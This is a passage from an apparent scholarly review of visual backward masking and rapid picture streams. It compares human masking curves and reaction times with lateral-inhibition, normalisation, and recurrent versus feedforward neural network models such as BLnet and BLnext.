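A is a unit's activity and τ is its time constant. The function h sets negative values to zero and multiplies positive ones by a constant. Because inhibition reaches further than excitation, the sheets strengthen the edges of a pattern and suppress its regular interior. This explains the vernier experiments. The edges of a 5-element grating are close enough to the vernier to suppress it, but those of a 25-element grating are too far away. Removing two elements from the large grating creates new edges near enough to suppress the vernier.

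Hermens and colleagues simulated a small filled square followed by a square outline around it, each shown for 12 ms, at SOAs from 0 to 84 ms. They measured visibility as the excitatory activity at the target's position 80 ms after target onset. With the target's intensity at 0.5, a mask of intensity 0.7 or 1.1 gave a Type B curve, with the dip at a shorter SOA for the stronger mask. A mask of 2.5 gave a Type A curve. They could not prove that their network works by mask blocking, but it behaves as if it does. None of their simulations has produced curves that cross.

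The reading at 80 ms explains part of this result. A mask that arrives at 84 ms cannot change a value already taken, which guarantees the recovery at the longest SOAs. The reading time does not explain the recovery at the shortest SOAs, which is harder to produce. They also obtained Type B masking when they summed the activity over time instead.

They modeled practice, one of the two effects that Bridgeman's comparison had left unexplained, as an earlier reading. In an experiment by Hogben and Di Lollo, practice weakened metacontrast but did not change the SOA of strongest masking. If practice strengthened the target signal, mask blocking would move the dip. An earlier reading in the model raises the whole curve and leaves the dip in place. However, the model's dip was at 40 ms and the human one at 80 ms, and the simulated curves stayed roughly parallel while the human curves converged at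 short and long SOAs.

The model fails badly when the mask covers the target. The mask and target add activity to the same units, so in the model a regular mask on top of the target makes the target easier to see than no mask. This problem is smaller in recognition networks because they have separate units for many features.

The mask's layout can also determine which type of curve appears. *Spatial processing and visual backward masking* describes an experiment with a 20 ms vernier and a 20 ms mask of vertical lines beside it. One line on each side gave Type B masking. More lines gave Type A or flat curves, depending on the lines' length. Masking was weakest with six lines on each side, each twice as long as the vernier, although that mask had the most energy. A model that uses only the mask's strength and the SOA, like the calculation above, cannot reproduce this result.

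### A mask that appears with the target

Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2000), in *Competition for Consciousness Among Visual Events*, argued that the debate had focused on the wrong variable, the delay between target and mask onsets. Metacontrast researchers considered this delay essential, but Di Lollo and two other colleagues had shown in 1993 that masking can occur without it.

In one experiment, the target was a small outline square with a gap in one side, inside a larger square that served as the mask. Both appeared together for 10 ms. If both then disappeared, observers located the gap accurately. If the outer square stayed on alone for more than about 100–150 ms, they no longer saw the inner square, and the space inside the mask looked empty. Researchers call this common-onset masking.

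In a model that relies on bursts from onsets and offsets, no burst comes at the right moment to explain this masking. The target and mask appear together, so their onset bursts give the mask no advantage. The burst from the target's disappearance should impair the mask rather than the target. The mask's disappearance is irrelevant, since masking was just as strong when the mask stayed on until the observer had answered. Observers saw the target clearly when both squares ended together, so it was not too brief to see. A mask that came on first and ended with the target did not impair it, so the mask's longer duration alone does not explain the effect.

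Di Lollo and colleagues proposed that seeing requires several rounds of exchange between levels. A first wave of signals reaches higher areas, whose units respond to whole configurations but locate them poorly. These areas send a tentative interpretation back to lower-level units, which encode position precisely and compare the interpretation with their current activity. If the picture has not changed, the two match and the interpretation becomes stable. If only the mask remains, the interpretation "target and mask" conflicts with activity for the mask alone. Processing then starts again from the current input, and the observer sees only the mask. They call this object substitution.

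The same account can also explain the ordinary U. In the usual experiment at an SOA of 0, target and mask begin and end together, so no mask remains to conflict with the returning description. At an intermediate SOA, only the mask remains when the description returns. At a long SOA, the exchange is over before the mask appears. If this account is right, recovery at the shortest SOA depends on the mask's duration and should disappear when the mask outlasts the target.

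Di Lollo and colleagues distinguished two masking effects. The early effect depended on physical conditions, such as the light level to which the eyes had adapted. The later one depended on attention and grew with the number of items in the display. With more items, attention takes longer to reach the target, so more rounds of re-entrant exchange take place while only the mask is visible. They reported an excellent fit from a computational model of this re-entrant process.

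### The reply without re-entry

Francis and Frouke Hermens responded in 2002 by simulating existing metacontrast models, which also produced common-onset masking even though none had the re-entrant mechanism. In these models, activity from the target lingers after the target disappears, and the longer the mask stays on, the longer it inhibits that activity. The argument about bursts left out models in which a mask inhibits for as long as it is present.

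To reproduce the effect of the number of items, Francis and Hermens assumed that more distractors make the mask stronger. Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2002), in *Object Substitution Without Reentry?*, objected that this was an inappropriate way to model attention and that the simulations ignored important aspects of their results.

The objection about attention has some force. Adding distractors does not physically change the mask, so the mask's greater strength must come from a process that the model does not contain. But the alternative assumption, that attention arrives later when there are more items, can also be modelled without re-entry. Bridgeman (2008), in *Common-onset masking simulated with a distributed-code model*, obtained common-onset masking from lateral inhibition and qualitatively reproduced the attention effect by varying how long the model analyses the activity. Hermens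 and colleagues tried both assumptions in their 2008 network, with a target among three distractors and four dots around each item as the mask. Varying the mask's intensity matched the data slightly better than varying the reading time.

We cannot choose between re-entrant and lateral models on the basis of common-onset masking or its growth with the number of items. Both kinds of model are recurrent, since lateral inhibition among units is also a loop. The dispute is about whether signals must return from a higher level. The spiking model of *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition*, which has no feedback, also produces a U-shaped metacontrast curve, and with longer masks the curve splits into two dips, as human curves can. Masking in that model is strongest when the target disappears just as the mask appears or disappears, rather than at a particular SOA.

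### Who owns the edge

*Border-ownership reversals determine the strength of metacontrast masking* (September 2026) approached the question through the edges that target and mask share. People see the edge between a black bar and a grey background as belonging to the bar, and many neurons in mid-level visual areas respond differently depending on which side owns an edge. When two flanking bars replace the target, their inner edges lie exactly where the target's edges were, but those edges now belong to the flankers, and the target's former location becomes background.

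The researchers compared this ordinary mask with one that had the same two bars plus extra black areas that made the space between them look like a capital I. With the second mask, the central region kept its edges. People judged which of two target bars was longer. In the first experiment, they needed to see the target for an average of 78 ms with the ordinary mask and 67 ms with the other to reach a set level of accuracy. The second experiment used a 67 ms target and a 200 ms mask, and its analysis included 15 people. Accuracy was the same with both masks at SOAs of 0 and 17 ms, but lower with the ordinary mask at 50, 67 and 83 ms. The dip at intermediate SOAs therefore depended on a change in the mask that did not affect its contact with the target.

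The two masks still differed in how much black they contained, so a third experiment used two almost identical masks. One looked like two transparent bars crossing, and the other, with slightly rounded inner corners, looked like four separate rectangles. The target was a checkerboard at the centre, and people compared its contrast with that of another checkerboard. The four rectangles lowered its apparent contrast more at the same three SOAs; with this mask, the checkerboard's edges are seen as belonging to the rectangles. The effect was small, a 2–3% reduction in perceived contrast, and most people showed a mixture of Type A and Type B masking.

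The researchers argue that neither inhibition between the contours of target and mask nor two-channel models can explain these differences, because the contours hardly differed and the bursts from the two masks were matched. This argument is convincing against models in which only the nearest edges and the strength of the onset matter, but less so against a network like that of Hermens and colleagues, where small irregularities near the target change the result. Rounded corners next to a checkerboard are such an irregularity, so running that network on these masks would show whether lateral interactions can produce the differences.

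Their own explanation adds an account of Type B masking, which Lamme's theory lacked. Signals take roughly 50 ms to return to V1 from higher areas. If a mask appears at about that delay, its strong onset burst reaches V1 just as feedback about the target returns. If the mask appears with the target, its burst arrives too early to collide with the feedback. If the mask also reverses the ownership of the edges, the neurons that had sustained the target as a figure stop firing, and the exchange between V1 and higher areas ends. The researchers did not record from neurons in this study, so this remains a proposal based on earlier recordings. It also cannot explain common-onset masking unless a mask that stays on can end the exchange without a burst.

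One timing detail is unclear. The paper describes the difference between the masks as strongest at an SOA of 50 ms, when the mask appeared as the target disappeared. But with the stated target duration of 67 ms, the two would have overlapped for 17 ms. This matters for the spiking model, which depends on the mask appearing just as the target disappears.

### Symmetry, and a late signal in the brain

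Type B masking also affects judgments about whole shapes, not just edges and brightness. Contemori, Musa and colleagues (2026), in *The neural correlates of metacontrast masking are stimulus specific*, presented eight-sided shapes for 20 ms, followed by a ring, and asked people to judge symmetry, which requires comparing parts across the whole shape. People did worst at the middle of the three SOAs (10, 50 and 200 ms). Three SOAs are enough to show a U-shaped curve but not to locate its lowest point.

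They also recorded EEG to look for activity with the same U-shape. An earlier study by Aydın and colleagues had measured how far the brain's response to target and mask together departs from the sum of its responses to each alone. For contour judgements, this interaction changed steadily with SOA in the window from 160 to 300 ms, and had the U-shape of the behaviour in the window from 300 to 550 ms. For symmetry judgements, neither window followed the behaviour well. A signal that normally marks regular patterns, measured between about 276 and 424 ms, followed it better, and people were less accurate when the mask suppressed this signal more.

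Signals this late could reflect feedback, but they come long after the first pass, so they would also reflect any earlier loss. Contemori and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the critical period depends on the stimulus and the task. Their work is a conference poster, and its analyses linking brain activity to accuracy were exploratory.

### Masking by normalisation

Normalisation is a computation in which a neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours. Chapman and Denison (2025), in *A dynamic spatiotemporal normalization model captures perceptual and neural effects*, extended it over time. Their model has 12 units, each preferring a different orientation. The excitatory drive e of a unit is a weighted sum of its recent input, with weights that decay over a time constant τ_E. The suppressive drive s pools the excitatory drives of all the units, and a second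 time constant, τ_S, spreads it further into the past. The response r then follows

τ_R · dr/dt = −r + e / (s + σⁿ)

where σ is a constant that keeps the bottom of the fraction above zero, n is an exponent of 1.5 and τ_R is 52 ms.

Suppose the target has disappeared, its unit's remaining drive is 0.2, and the pool is also 0.2. With the model's σ of 0.1, σⁿ is about 0.03, and the response approaches 0.2/0.23, or 0.86. If a mask of another orientation adds 0.8 to the pool, the response approaches 0.2/1.03, or 0.19. The mask suppresses the target through division alone, with no signal from a higher layer.

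Chapman and Denison measured this with a masking index:

masking index = 1 − (summed response to the target with the mask) / (summed response without it)

If the sums are 60 and 100, the index is 0.4. It describes a unit's activity at a single SOA, unlike Tang and colleagues' index of the same name. With τ_E at 100 ms and τ_S at 50 ms, a mask suppressed the target's response at an SOA of 250 ms but not at 500 ms. When τ_E was zero, there was no masking, because no target activity was left when the mask arrived. Lengthening τ_S weakened masking.

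Masking weakened as the SOA increased, and Chapman and Denison report no U-shaped curve. Judging from the equations, this may be because the pool sums excitatory drives before the division, so the mask contributes its full drive however active the target is. If the pool summed the divided responses instead, a strong target could weaken the mask's contribution, and a modeller could test whether a dip appears.

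The time scale also differs from that of metacontrast. Chapman and Denison wanted to explain why a high-contrast pattern impairs judgements of another that appears 250 ms earlier or later. Their model best reproduced the impairment in both directions with τ_E at 300–600 ms and τ_S at 50–200 ms. With τ_E at 400 ms and τ_S at 100 ms, the suppression should disappear only at SOAs of 700–1,000 ms, far beyond those at which metacontrast normally ends.

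### What a recognition network would need

The models that produce the U take a bar, a square or a few lines as input, and the modeller reads the activity at the target's location. They do not recognise photographs. The three recognition networks of the previous section do classify pictures, but none has been shown to produce a Type B curve. All three were tested with masks that cover the target, which tend to give Type A curves in people too, so the lack of a Type B curve reflects a gap in the tests more than a failure of the networks.

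A fair test would use a brief mask around the target with no more energy than the target, because the models above lose their dip when the mask is strong. The calculation with halving activity suggests that, at the shortest SOA, the network's layers should respond weakly to the mask and strongly to the target, and that the response to the mask should grow with the delay. If accuracy dips without that change, the network has some other mechanism, such as fusing target and mask into a figure that it can still classify. Keeping the mask on after a simultaneous onset would separate the possibilities further, since the recovery at an SOA of 0 should shrink if it depends on target and mask ending together.

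The step length also limits such a test. A network whose step represents 70 ms, as BLnet's might, has at most one non-zero SOA in the range of the human dip and cannot show performance recovering on both sides of the dip.

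## Rapid streams of pictures

In a rapid stream, each picture masks the one before it, and the SOA equals the picture duration. At 13 ms per picture, people do slightly better than guessing, and researchers disagree about why. People should fail at that speed if recognition required signals to travel up the visual system and back while the target was still being processed at its lowest levels.

### Detection at 13 ms a picture

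Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, showed people streams of six colour photographs at 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms each and asked whether any picture fitted a short description, such as "bear catching fish". The photographs were new to them, and the target picture was never first or last. A quarter of the trials had no target. One group of 16 read the description just before the stream, and another group of 16 read it 200 ms after the last picture disappeared.

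Both groups did better than chance at every duration. At 13 ms, Potter and colleagues' test statistics imply a mean d′ of about 0.7 for the group that read the description first and 1.1 for the other group. For an observer with no bias, a d′ of 1.1 means about 71% hits and 29% false alarms. With 12 pictures and 32 new people, the mean d′ values were about 0.5 and 0.4, respectively.

After each trial with a target, people also chose between two pictures that both fitted the description. In the first experiment they chose correctly 73% of the time if they had reported the target and 52% of the time, close to guessing, if they had missed it. So when people detected a picture, they usually remembered more than its general meaning.

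Potter and colleagues cite an estimate that a round trip between higher and lower visual areas takes at least 50 ms. They argue that if recognition required a round trip, detection should collapse at durations below 50 ms, but it declined gradually. People also succeeded when the description came after the pictures, so they did not need to prepare for a particular kind of picture. They were not simply holding two or three pictures in memory, because doubling the length of the stream lowered d′ only from 1.33 to 1.06, averaged over durations. Potter and colleagues conclude that a single forward pass can be enough to extract a scene's meaning, although they accept that behaviour alone cannot entirely rule out feedback.

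Weak masking of targets near the end of the stream explains little of the result. A target in fifth place is followed by only one picture and then a blank screen. People detected these targets slightly more often (75%, against 69–71% in the other positions, all durations pooled), but there was no such advantage in the longer streams.

### Photographs as masks

A more serious objection is that photographs may be poor masks throughout the stream. Many contain large areas without edges, such as sky, and where the next picture has such an area, the visual system may keep processing the target for longer than 13 ms. Sörensen and colleagues cite experiments in which geometric patterns and textures replaced the other photographs, and people no longer detected the target above chance at 13 ms.

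The most effective mask depends on how long the pictures are shown, which matters when choosing masks for a network. Dense tangles of coloured lines are especially effective at short durations because they cover the whole picture with edges. Between such masks, people fail at 13 and 27 ms but succeed at 53 ms. Photographs are the stronger masks at 53 and 80 ms, plausibly because lines strongly drive the early visual areas, which the target's signals reach first, while photographs also drive the higher areas that the signals reach later.

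A threshold between 27 and 53 ms is compatible with a 50 ms feedback round trip, but also with a feedforward system that needs a few tens of milliseconds of clean input. With line masks, people need about 35 ms per picture to recognise a scene, roughly as long as they need to judge the tilt or colour of a single line. If judging a line takes no feedback, recognising a scene probably takes none either, but nobody has established the premise about lines.

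Hagmann and Potter (2016), in *Ultrafast scene detection and recognition with limited visual information*, examined another way higher areas might help. A coarse version of the scene, containing only its broad patches of light and dark, might reach these areas quickly and let them predict the rest. According to *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity*, people detected colour, greyscale and blurred pictures at durations below 80 ms, but could not reliably detect pictures with only the coarse information even at 80 ms. The coarse signal is therefore not enough by itself to identify a picture, though it could still speed up the processing of finer detail. This finding does not affect the objection about weak masks.

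### Networks that watch the stream

Sörensen and colleagues showed Potter and colleagues' streams to 36 people, at 13, 40, 80 and 160 ms per picture, and then to a set of networks. Each person saw 176 streams, once each, and read the description beforehand. The participants' average d′ was above zero at every duration and increased with duration.

The networks differed in whether they had lateral loops and whether activity carried over from one picture to the next. BLnext received the stream as a sequence, so activity from earlier pictures was still present when a new one arrived. The other networks processed each picture separately. BLnet had the same weights as BLnext, but the researchers reset it before each picture. The two feedforward networks, B and B-D, had no loops. B made a single pass through the same layers, and B-D had extra weights to match the total in BLnet. All of the networks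 had learned the ecoset categories.

The prototype readout described earlier produced a peak correlation for each network on every stream, and each network's d′ was calculated from these peaks. For a network that processes pictures separately, the peak is the highest correlation among the six pictures. Building the prototypes from 50 or 100 search results instead of ten lowered d′ in all the networks but left the pattern of results the same.

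| Network | Lateral loops | Activity carried between pictures | Weights (millions) | d′ compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLnext | Yes | Yes | 28.9 | Covers the human range from 13 to 80 ms; too low at 160 ms |
| BLnet | Yes | No | 28.9 | Far too high at 13 to 80 ms; reaches the human level at 160 ms |
| B | No | No | 11.0 | Far too high at 13 to 80 ms |
| B-D | No | No | 28.9 | Far too high at 13 to 80 ms |

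A single step of BLnet outperformed people at 80 ms per picture. The reset marks exactly when one picture ends and the next begins, which people have to work out. BLnext has no reset, and its d′ rose gradually with the number of steps per picture, starting above zero at one step.

This agreement is easier to achieve than it looks, because a step has no fixed length in milliseconds. BLnext counts as matching people at 40 ms if its d′ equals theirs at some number of steps, so any network whose d′ starts low and climbs smoothly past the human value for 80 ms would pass. The failure at 160 ms is more informative, because no number of steps brought BLnext up to the human level.

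In a stricter test, Sörensen and colleagues compared individual streams, correlating the proportion of people who said "yes" to each one with the network's peak. The highest correlation one could expect, called the noise ceiling, depends on how well people agree with one another. All the networks came fairly close to the ceiling at 13 ms, where the recurrent ones reached its lower bound. No network reached the lower bound at 40 or 80 ms. Averaged over the three durations, the recurrent networks predicted people's answers better than the feedforward ones did, including B-D, which has an equal number of weights.

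### What carrying activity over does

Suppose a network has one unit for each picture in the stream. Each unit receives an input of 1 at every step while its picture is shown, and keeps a fixed proportion of its activity from one step to the next. The table shows the unit for the third picture, the target, at the last step before the picture changes.

| Activity kept per step | Steps per picture | Activity of the target's unit | Target's share of all activity |
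|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| None | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 57% |
| 50% | 4 | 1.88 | 94% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 90% | 4 | 3.44 | 48% |

Memory strengthens the response to a picture that stays on, but when pictures change at every step, it adds nothing to the response to the target and leaves interfering activity from the two earlier pictures. A long memory gives the strongest response in the slow stream but also the most interference. Resetting the network before each picture would give a response of 3.44 with no interference, which is why BLnet performs too well to be a model of people. In a trained network, the loops also transform the activity they carry, so showing a picture for longer can help more than simple addition would.

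Sörensen and colleagues measured this loss in accuracy with 500 streams of six ecoset pictures, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five at that step. At one step per picture, BLnext was only slightly better than chance, although the networks that processed each picture separately did well. BLnext improved steadily in slower streams but stayed slightly behind those networks even at more than ten steps per picture.

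A network can reduce the clutter by becoming less responsive to whatever it has just seen. In the adaptation that the researchers added to BLnext, each unit has a suppression level s that follows its own recent activity a:

a(t) = f[ input − 0.7 · s(t) ]

s(t) = 0.96 · s(t−1) + 0.04 · a(t−1)

With a constant input of 1 and no loops, a unit's activity starts at 1, falls to 0.84 by the eighth step and eventually settles near 0.59. A unit that has been silent responds to its first input with an activity of 1, so a new picture stands out against the old one. Adaptation improved BLnext when each picture lasted at least two steps, but it did not help BLnet, which has no old pictures to suppress.

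This form of adaptation is too strong for slow streams. It keeps suppressing a picture that the network still needs, and d′ fell as the steps per picture increased. A second version, which combines a fast and a slow decay to approximate a power law, suppressed long-lasting pictures less and kept d′ high. Sörensen and colleagues took the first version's settings from other researchers' earlier fits to single neurons and did not tune them to this task.

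### The shortfall at 160 ms

BLnet could have fallen short at 160 ms because lateral loops are not enough for slow streams, or because converting it to run on long sequences damaged it. In their later thesis chapter, Sörensen and colleagues ran the same streams through their BLresnet networks, which also have only lateral loops but were stable over time from the start. BLresnet34 reached the human level at 160 ms, so top-down loops are not necessary to match people's average performance at that speed.

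BLresnet34 did better than people at 13 ms. The smaller network, BLresnet18, covered the human range from 13 to 80 ms but fell just short of the human level at 160 ms. A better recogniser seems to have a higher d′ at every speed, which closes the gap at 160 ms but puts the network above people at 13 ms. Neither network has the full human range, from barely detecting a picture at 13 ms to detecting it easily at 160 ms. People's d′ falls more than BLresnet34's when the stream speeds up. Blending in the eye, which the network lacks, could contribute to this.

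A version of BLnext trained on ImageNet instead of ecoset had a lower d′ throughout and was not above chance at one step per picture. The researchers suspect that ecoset's smaller set of categories suited the prototype readout. The retrained version of BLnext that was less stable over time stopped improving after six steps per picture.

### Whether success at 13 ms means no recurrence

Sörensen and colleagues treat one model step as equivalent to the feedforward sweep, and they take BLnext's success at one step per picture as a proof of principle that a sweep can be enough for this task. The ImageNet version fails, so the result supports this claim only for one set of weights and one readout. One step per picture is also not quite a feedforward run, because the lateral input at every step after the first comes from another picture. The peak correlation may also fall on the step after the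 target, when the target's trace has already passed through the recurrent connections. Setting the lateral weights to zero and rerunning the streams would show how much of the d′ remains without them.

The comparison of individual streams suggests the opposite. People's answers at 13 ms agreed best with BLnext at more than one step per picture. BLnet predicted people's answers as well as BLnext did, even though Sörensen and colleagues reset it before every picture, so that no picture could mask another. This casts doubt on their view that a recurrent network predicts the answers better because it captures how strongly the pictures in a given stream mask the target. The advantage of recurrent networks may instead come from the way loops refine the response to a single picture, making some targets resemble their description more than others.

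The human result does not rule out recurrence either, because the brain can keep processing a picture after its 13 ms on the screen. Potter and colleagues compare the visual system to a car wash, with several pictures in the line at once, each at a different stage. They cite earlier recordings in which neurons high in the monkey visual system still responded selectively at 14 ms a picture, though less strongly than at slower rates. To explain how people can answer a question that comes 200 ms after the stream, they suggest that local recurrent networks briefly keep the meanings of several pictures active. Their feedforward account therefore does not require signals to return to lower areas for recognition, but it does include recurrence at the top of the visual system.

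Recordings from people suggest something similar. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, 17 people watched streams of 11 pictures at 17 or 34 ms each, with a face or an object in the middle. Sörensen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the visual cortex can represent several pictures at once, even at 17 ms each, and think local and top-down recurrence probably help it do so.

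So success at 13 ms is good evidence that a picture need not stay undisturbed in the early visual areas until feedback returns, though this depends on how well photographs mask each other. We can infer very little from it about lateral recurrence, whose signals don't travel far and can act on a trace after the picture has gone.

The networks could help with the part that depends on masks. Sörensen and colleagues used only photographs in their streams, but people's results with other masks would be a harder test, because line masks disrupt performance more at 13 and 27 ms and photographs disrupt it more at 53 and 80 ms. A network that only adds up evidence and loses it to clutter would not obviously show that reversal. A network whose early layers respond to edges and whose later layers respond to objects might, if signals take time to pass between its layers. BLnext and the BLresnets carry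 each picture through all their layers in a single step, so they may be unable to show it.

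## Reaction times and the trade-off between speed and accuracy

In a rapid stream, the experimenter decides how long people see each picture. When a single picture stays on the screen, people decide when to answer, and their reaction times show three regular patterns. People are consistently slower with some pictures than with others. They make more mistakes when they hurry, which is called the speed-accuracy trade-off. Most of a person's reaction times are similar but a few are much longer, so the distribution is skewed to the right.

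A feedforward network that makes one pass through its layers takes the same time over every picture, so by itself it predicts neither differences in reaction time between pictures nor a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A recurrent network produces an output at every step and can stop at different steps for different pictures. Reaction times therefore seem to be a good test of recurrence, though the result depends on which pattern in them is tested and on how the modeller converts steps into time.

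### When the network stops

The usual stopping rule is an entropy threshold. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. It is largest when all the answers are equally likely, at 1 bit for two answers and about 10 bits for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The network stops at the first step where its entropy is below the threshold, and the number of that step is its reaction time. If the entropy never gets that low, the modeller takes the last step.

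The table follows two invented pictures through three steps of a network that chooses between two answers.

| Step | Hard picture: probability of the leading answer | Hard picture: entropy (bits) | Easy picture: probability of the leading answer | Easy picture: entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

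With a threshold of 0.8 bits, the network answers the hard picture at step 2 and the easy one at step 1. With a stricter threshold of 0.5 bits, it answers the hard picture at step 3 and the easy one still at step 1. The rule therefore reproduces two of the human patterns. Hard pictures take longer at any one threshold, and lowering the threshold makes the network slower but usually more accurate.

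Entropy does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a network that gives 0.95 probability to the wrong answer can have the same entropy as one that gives 0.95 to the right answer. An entropy threshold therefore produces a human-like trade-off between speed and accuracy only if the network is usually more confident when it is correct.

The result also depends on the readout. Spoerer and colleagues applied the entropy threshold to the average of all the outputs so far. For the hard picture, the averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.78, with entropies of 0.97, 0.88 and 0.75 bits. The entropy falls below the threshold of 0.8 only at step 3 and does not reach 0.5 within three steps.

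### BLnet against feedforward networks

To control for BLnet's extra weights, Spoerer and colleagues enlarged their feedforward network B in three ways, using wider filters (B-K), more features per layer (B-F) or more layers (B-D). B-D came closest to BLnet on ImageNet, less than two percentage points behind, and B-F was about four points behind. B-K did worse than B, although it did better on the training images, which suggests overfitting.

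They then varied BLnet's entropy threshold and plotted its accuracy against the average number of arithmetic operations it used per picture, which is proportional to its average number of steps. When BLnet used as many operations on average as B, B-F or B-D, its accuracy was nearly the same as theirs. The only significant difference was on ImageNet, where BLnet was 0.7 points less accurate than B. When BLnet ran for longer, it was more accurate than all of them.

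Most of this flexibility comes from stopping early on easy pictures. At one threshold that the researchers examined in detail, BLnet answered quickly for about half of the pictures and was very accurate on them. When BLnet instead ran for the same number of steps on every picture, it was somewhat less accurate than a feedforward network that used as many operations. These results show only that BLnet has a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and a separate experiment compared it with people.

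In that experiment, 20 people pressed one of two keys to sort 96 colour photographs into animate and inanimate, as quickly and accurately as they could. Half showed faces and bodies of people and animals, and the other half showed natural and human-made objects. Each object appeared by itself on grey for 500 ms, with no mask, and each person saw it six times. The median participant was right every time for 91 of the 96 photographs, but people's speed still varied reliably from photograph to photograph.

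To get comparable times from the networks, Spoerer and colleagues trained new animate-or-inanimate readouts on 899 other pictures. BLnet had a readout at each of its eight steps. The feedforward networks had readouts at eight depths, so they could also answer early by stopping partway through their layers. The researchers chose the entropy threshold that gave the highest correlation with average human times for 95 of the pictures and 19 of the people. They then used that threshold to predict the remaining person's time on the remaining picture, and repeated this for every person and picture, so no human time helped set the threshold used to predict it.

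The ecoset-trained BLnet predicted people's reaction times better than every feedforward network Spoerer and colleagues tried, including six popular networks from computer vision. The ImageNet-trained BLnet beat all but two of them. When Sörensen and colleagues repeated the analysis, both versions' predictions had an average correlation above 0.2 with individual people's times. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a person's times, but those times are noisy. Spoerer and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the noise ceiling by correlating each person's times with the average of the other 19, and every network fell significantly short of it.

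### What gave BLnet its advantage

The most informative control was B-U, a feedforward network made by unrolling BLnet's eight steps and giving each copy of a connection its own weight. B-U has as many operations and as many layers in sequence as BLnet, but more than seven times as many weights. It recognised more ImageNet pictures than BLnet but predicted human reaction times less well. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that reusing the same connections may be important for explaining these times.

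That conclusion is a little too strong, because the networks also had different readouts. BLnet's animacy readout was itself recurrent:

y(t) = σ( α · y(t−1) + w · p(t) + b )

Here y(t) is the readout's estimate at step t that the object is animate, p(t) is the network's activity compressed to 512 numbers, w and b are fitted weights and a bias, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The α term carries evidence over from the previous step. The feedforward networks had a separate readout at each depth, without the α term. BLnet therefore differed from B-U in reusing its weights and in having a readout that could accumulate evidence. Removing α from BLnet's readout, or adding it to B-U's, would show which difference mattered.

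Another reason for caution is that no feedforward network, even after training, predicted human reaction times significantly better than a BLnet with random weights, and some did significantly worse. This BLnet had learned nothing about objects, although its readout had learned to use the features its random weights produced. Part of BLnet's advantage must therefore come from its structure or its readout. Training also helped, since the ecoset-trained BLnet predicted human times better than the untrained one.

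### A more accurate network loses the correlation

Sörensen and colleagues found that the times of BLnet_v2, their more accurate retrained version of BLnet, did not correlate with human times. Both BLresnets also had weaker correlations than the original BLnet. These results count against the idea that recurrent networks predict human times because they recognise objects as people do, since a better network should then predict them at least as well.

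They suspected a ceiling effect. Telling animate from inanimate objects is easy for a good network, and the networks with weak correlations were close to perfect at their best step. If a network classifies nearly every picture correctly within the first two steps, its reaction times barely vary. For example, if it answers 94 of the 96 pictures at step 1 and the other two at step 2, its times can't show which of those 94 pictures people classify more slowly. A weaker network improves over several steps, so its times vary more across pictures.

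If this explanation is right, a readout on earlier layers should leave more room for reaction times to vary, because those layers are worse at telling animate from inanimate. For BLnet_v2 and the two BLresnets, the correlation with human times rose when the readout used earlier layers. For the original BLnet, it fell or stayed the same, depending on the training set. Across all the networks and layers, the correlation was higher where animacy performance was worse. With earlier layers, the BLresnets matched the original BLnet, while BLnet_v2 improved but remained below it.

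The confound is real, but it does not fully account for the accurate networks' poor results. High accuracy alone should not remove the range of reaction times, because the stopping rule uses entropy. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 at step 1 and 0.999 at step 2 is correct at both steps, but its entropy falls from 0.08 to 0.01 bits. With a threshold of 0.05 bits, it would stop at step 2 for this picture and at step 1 for one that reached 0.999 immediately. The accuracy ceiling matters only if the network's confidence also settles in the first steps, or if the remaining differences in confidence are unrelated to what people find hard.

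People are also at ceiling on this task, but their reaction times still vary. A good model of them would be nearly always right and still be slow for some pictures. Taking the answer from an earlier layer restores the variation by making the network less accurate than people. Sörensen and colleagues accept that the networks may trade speed for accuracy differently from people, which contradicts the earlier conclusion, and they leave open whether the mismatch comes from the entropy method or from something more fundamental. They also expect top-down recurrence to help with these unmasked pictures. They recommend that the next test require people to answer at set times, because participants who choose when to answer may differ in how much accuracy they give up for speed.

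### Answering at the beep

*SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) had already compared people with networks on a task of this kind. People saw an ImageNet photograph and clicked on one of 16 categories when a beep sounded. The beep came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the photograph appeared, depending on the block of trials. The photograph stayed on until the person answered. Some blocks used colour or greyscale photographs, and others added noise or blur. Of 193 online participants, the researchers kept the 148 who had answered within 100 ms of the beep on at least half of the trials.

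When people answer in their own time, the slow answers come mostly from hard pictures, so accuracy may seem to fall with time. A fixed deadline avoids this problem because accuracy at each deadline is measured over a whole set of pictures. Human accuracy rose gradually from near chance (6.25%) at the shortest deadline to a maximum of about 75%. Noise and blur lowered accuracy but hardly changed how steeply it rose.

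Subramanian and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same 16 categories and matched each network's five outputs, in order, to the five deadlines. One was a recurrent network with lateral loops, like those Spoerer's group had built. MSDNet and SCAN are feedforward networks with exits at several depths. CNet is a feedforward network in which signals take time to pass from one block of layers to the next, while skip connections let part of the signal jump ahead. At the first step only the lowest block has finished processing, so CNet's early outputs are based on incomplete processing.

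CNet's curves had the lowest error relative to the human curves, and it was the only network whose accuracy across categories and deadlines correlated above 0.5 with people's. The recurrent network and MSDNet fitted the human curves worst. A version of CNet without overlapping processing, which reads out one more block at each step, did about as well as the full version. No network matched the constant steepness of the human curves.

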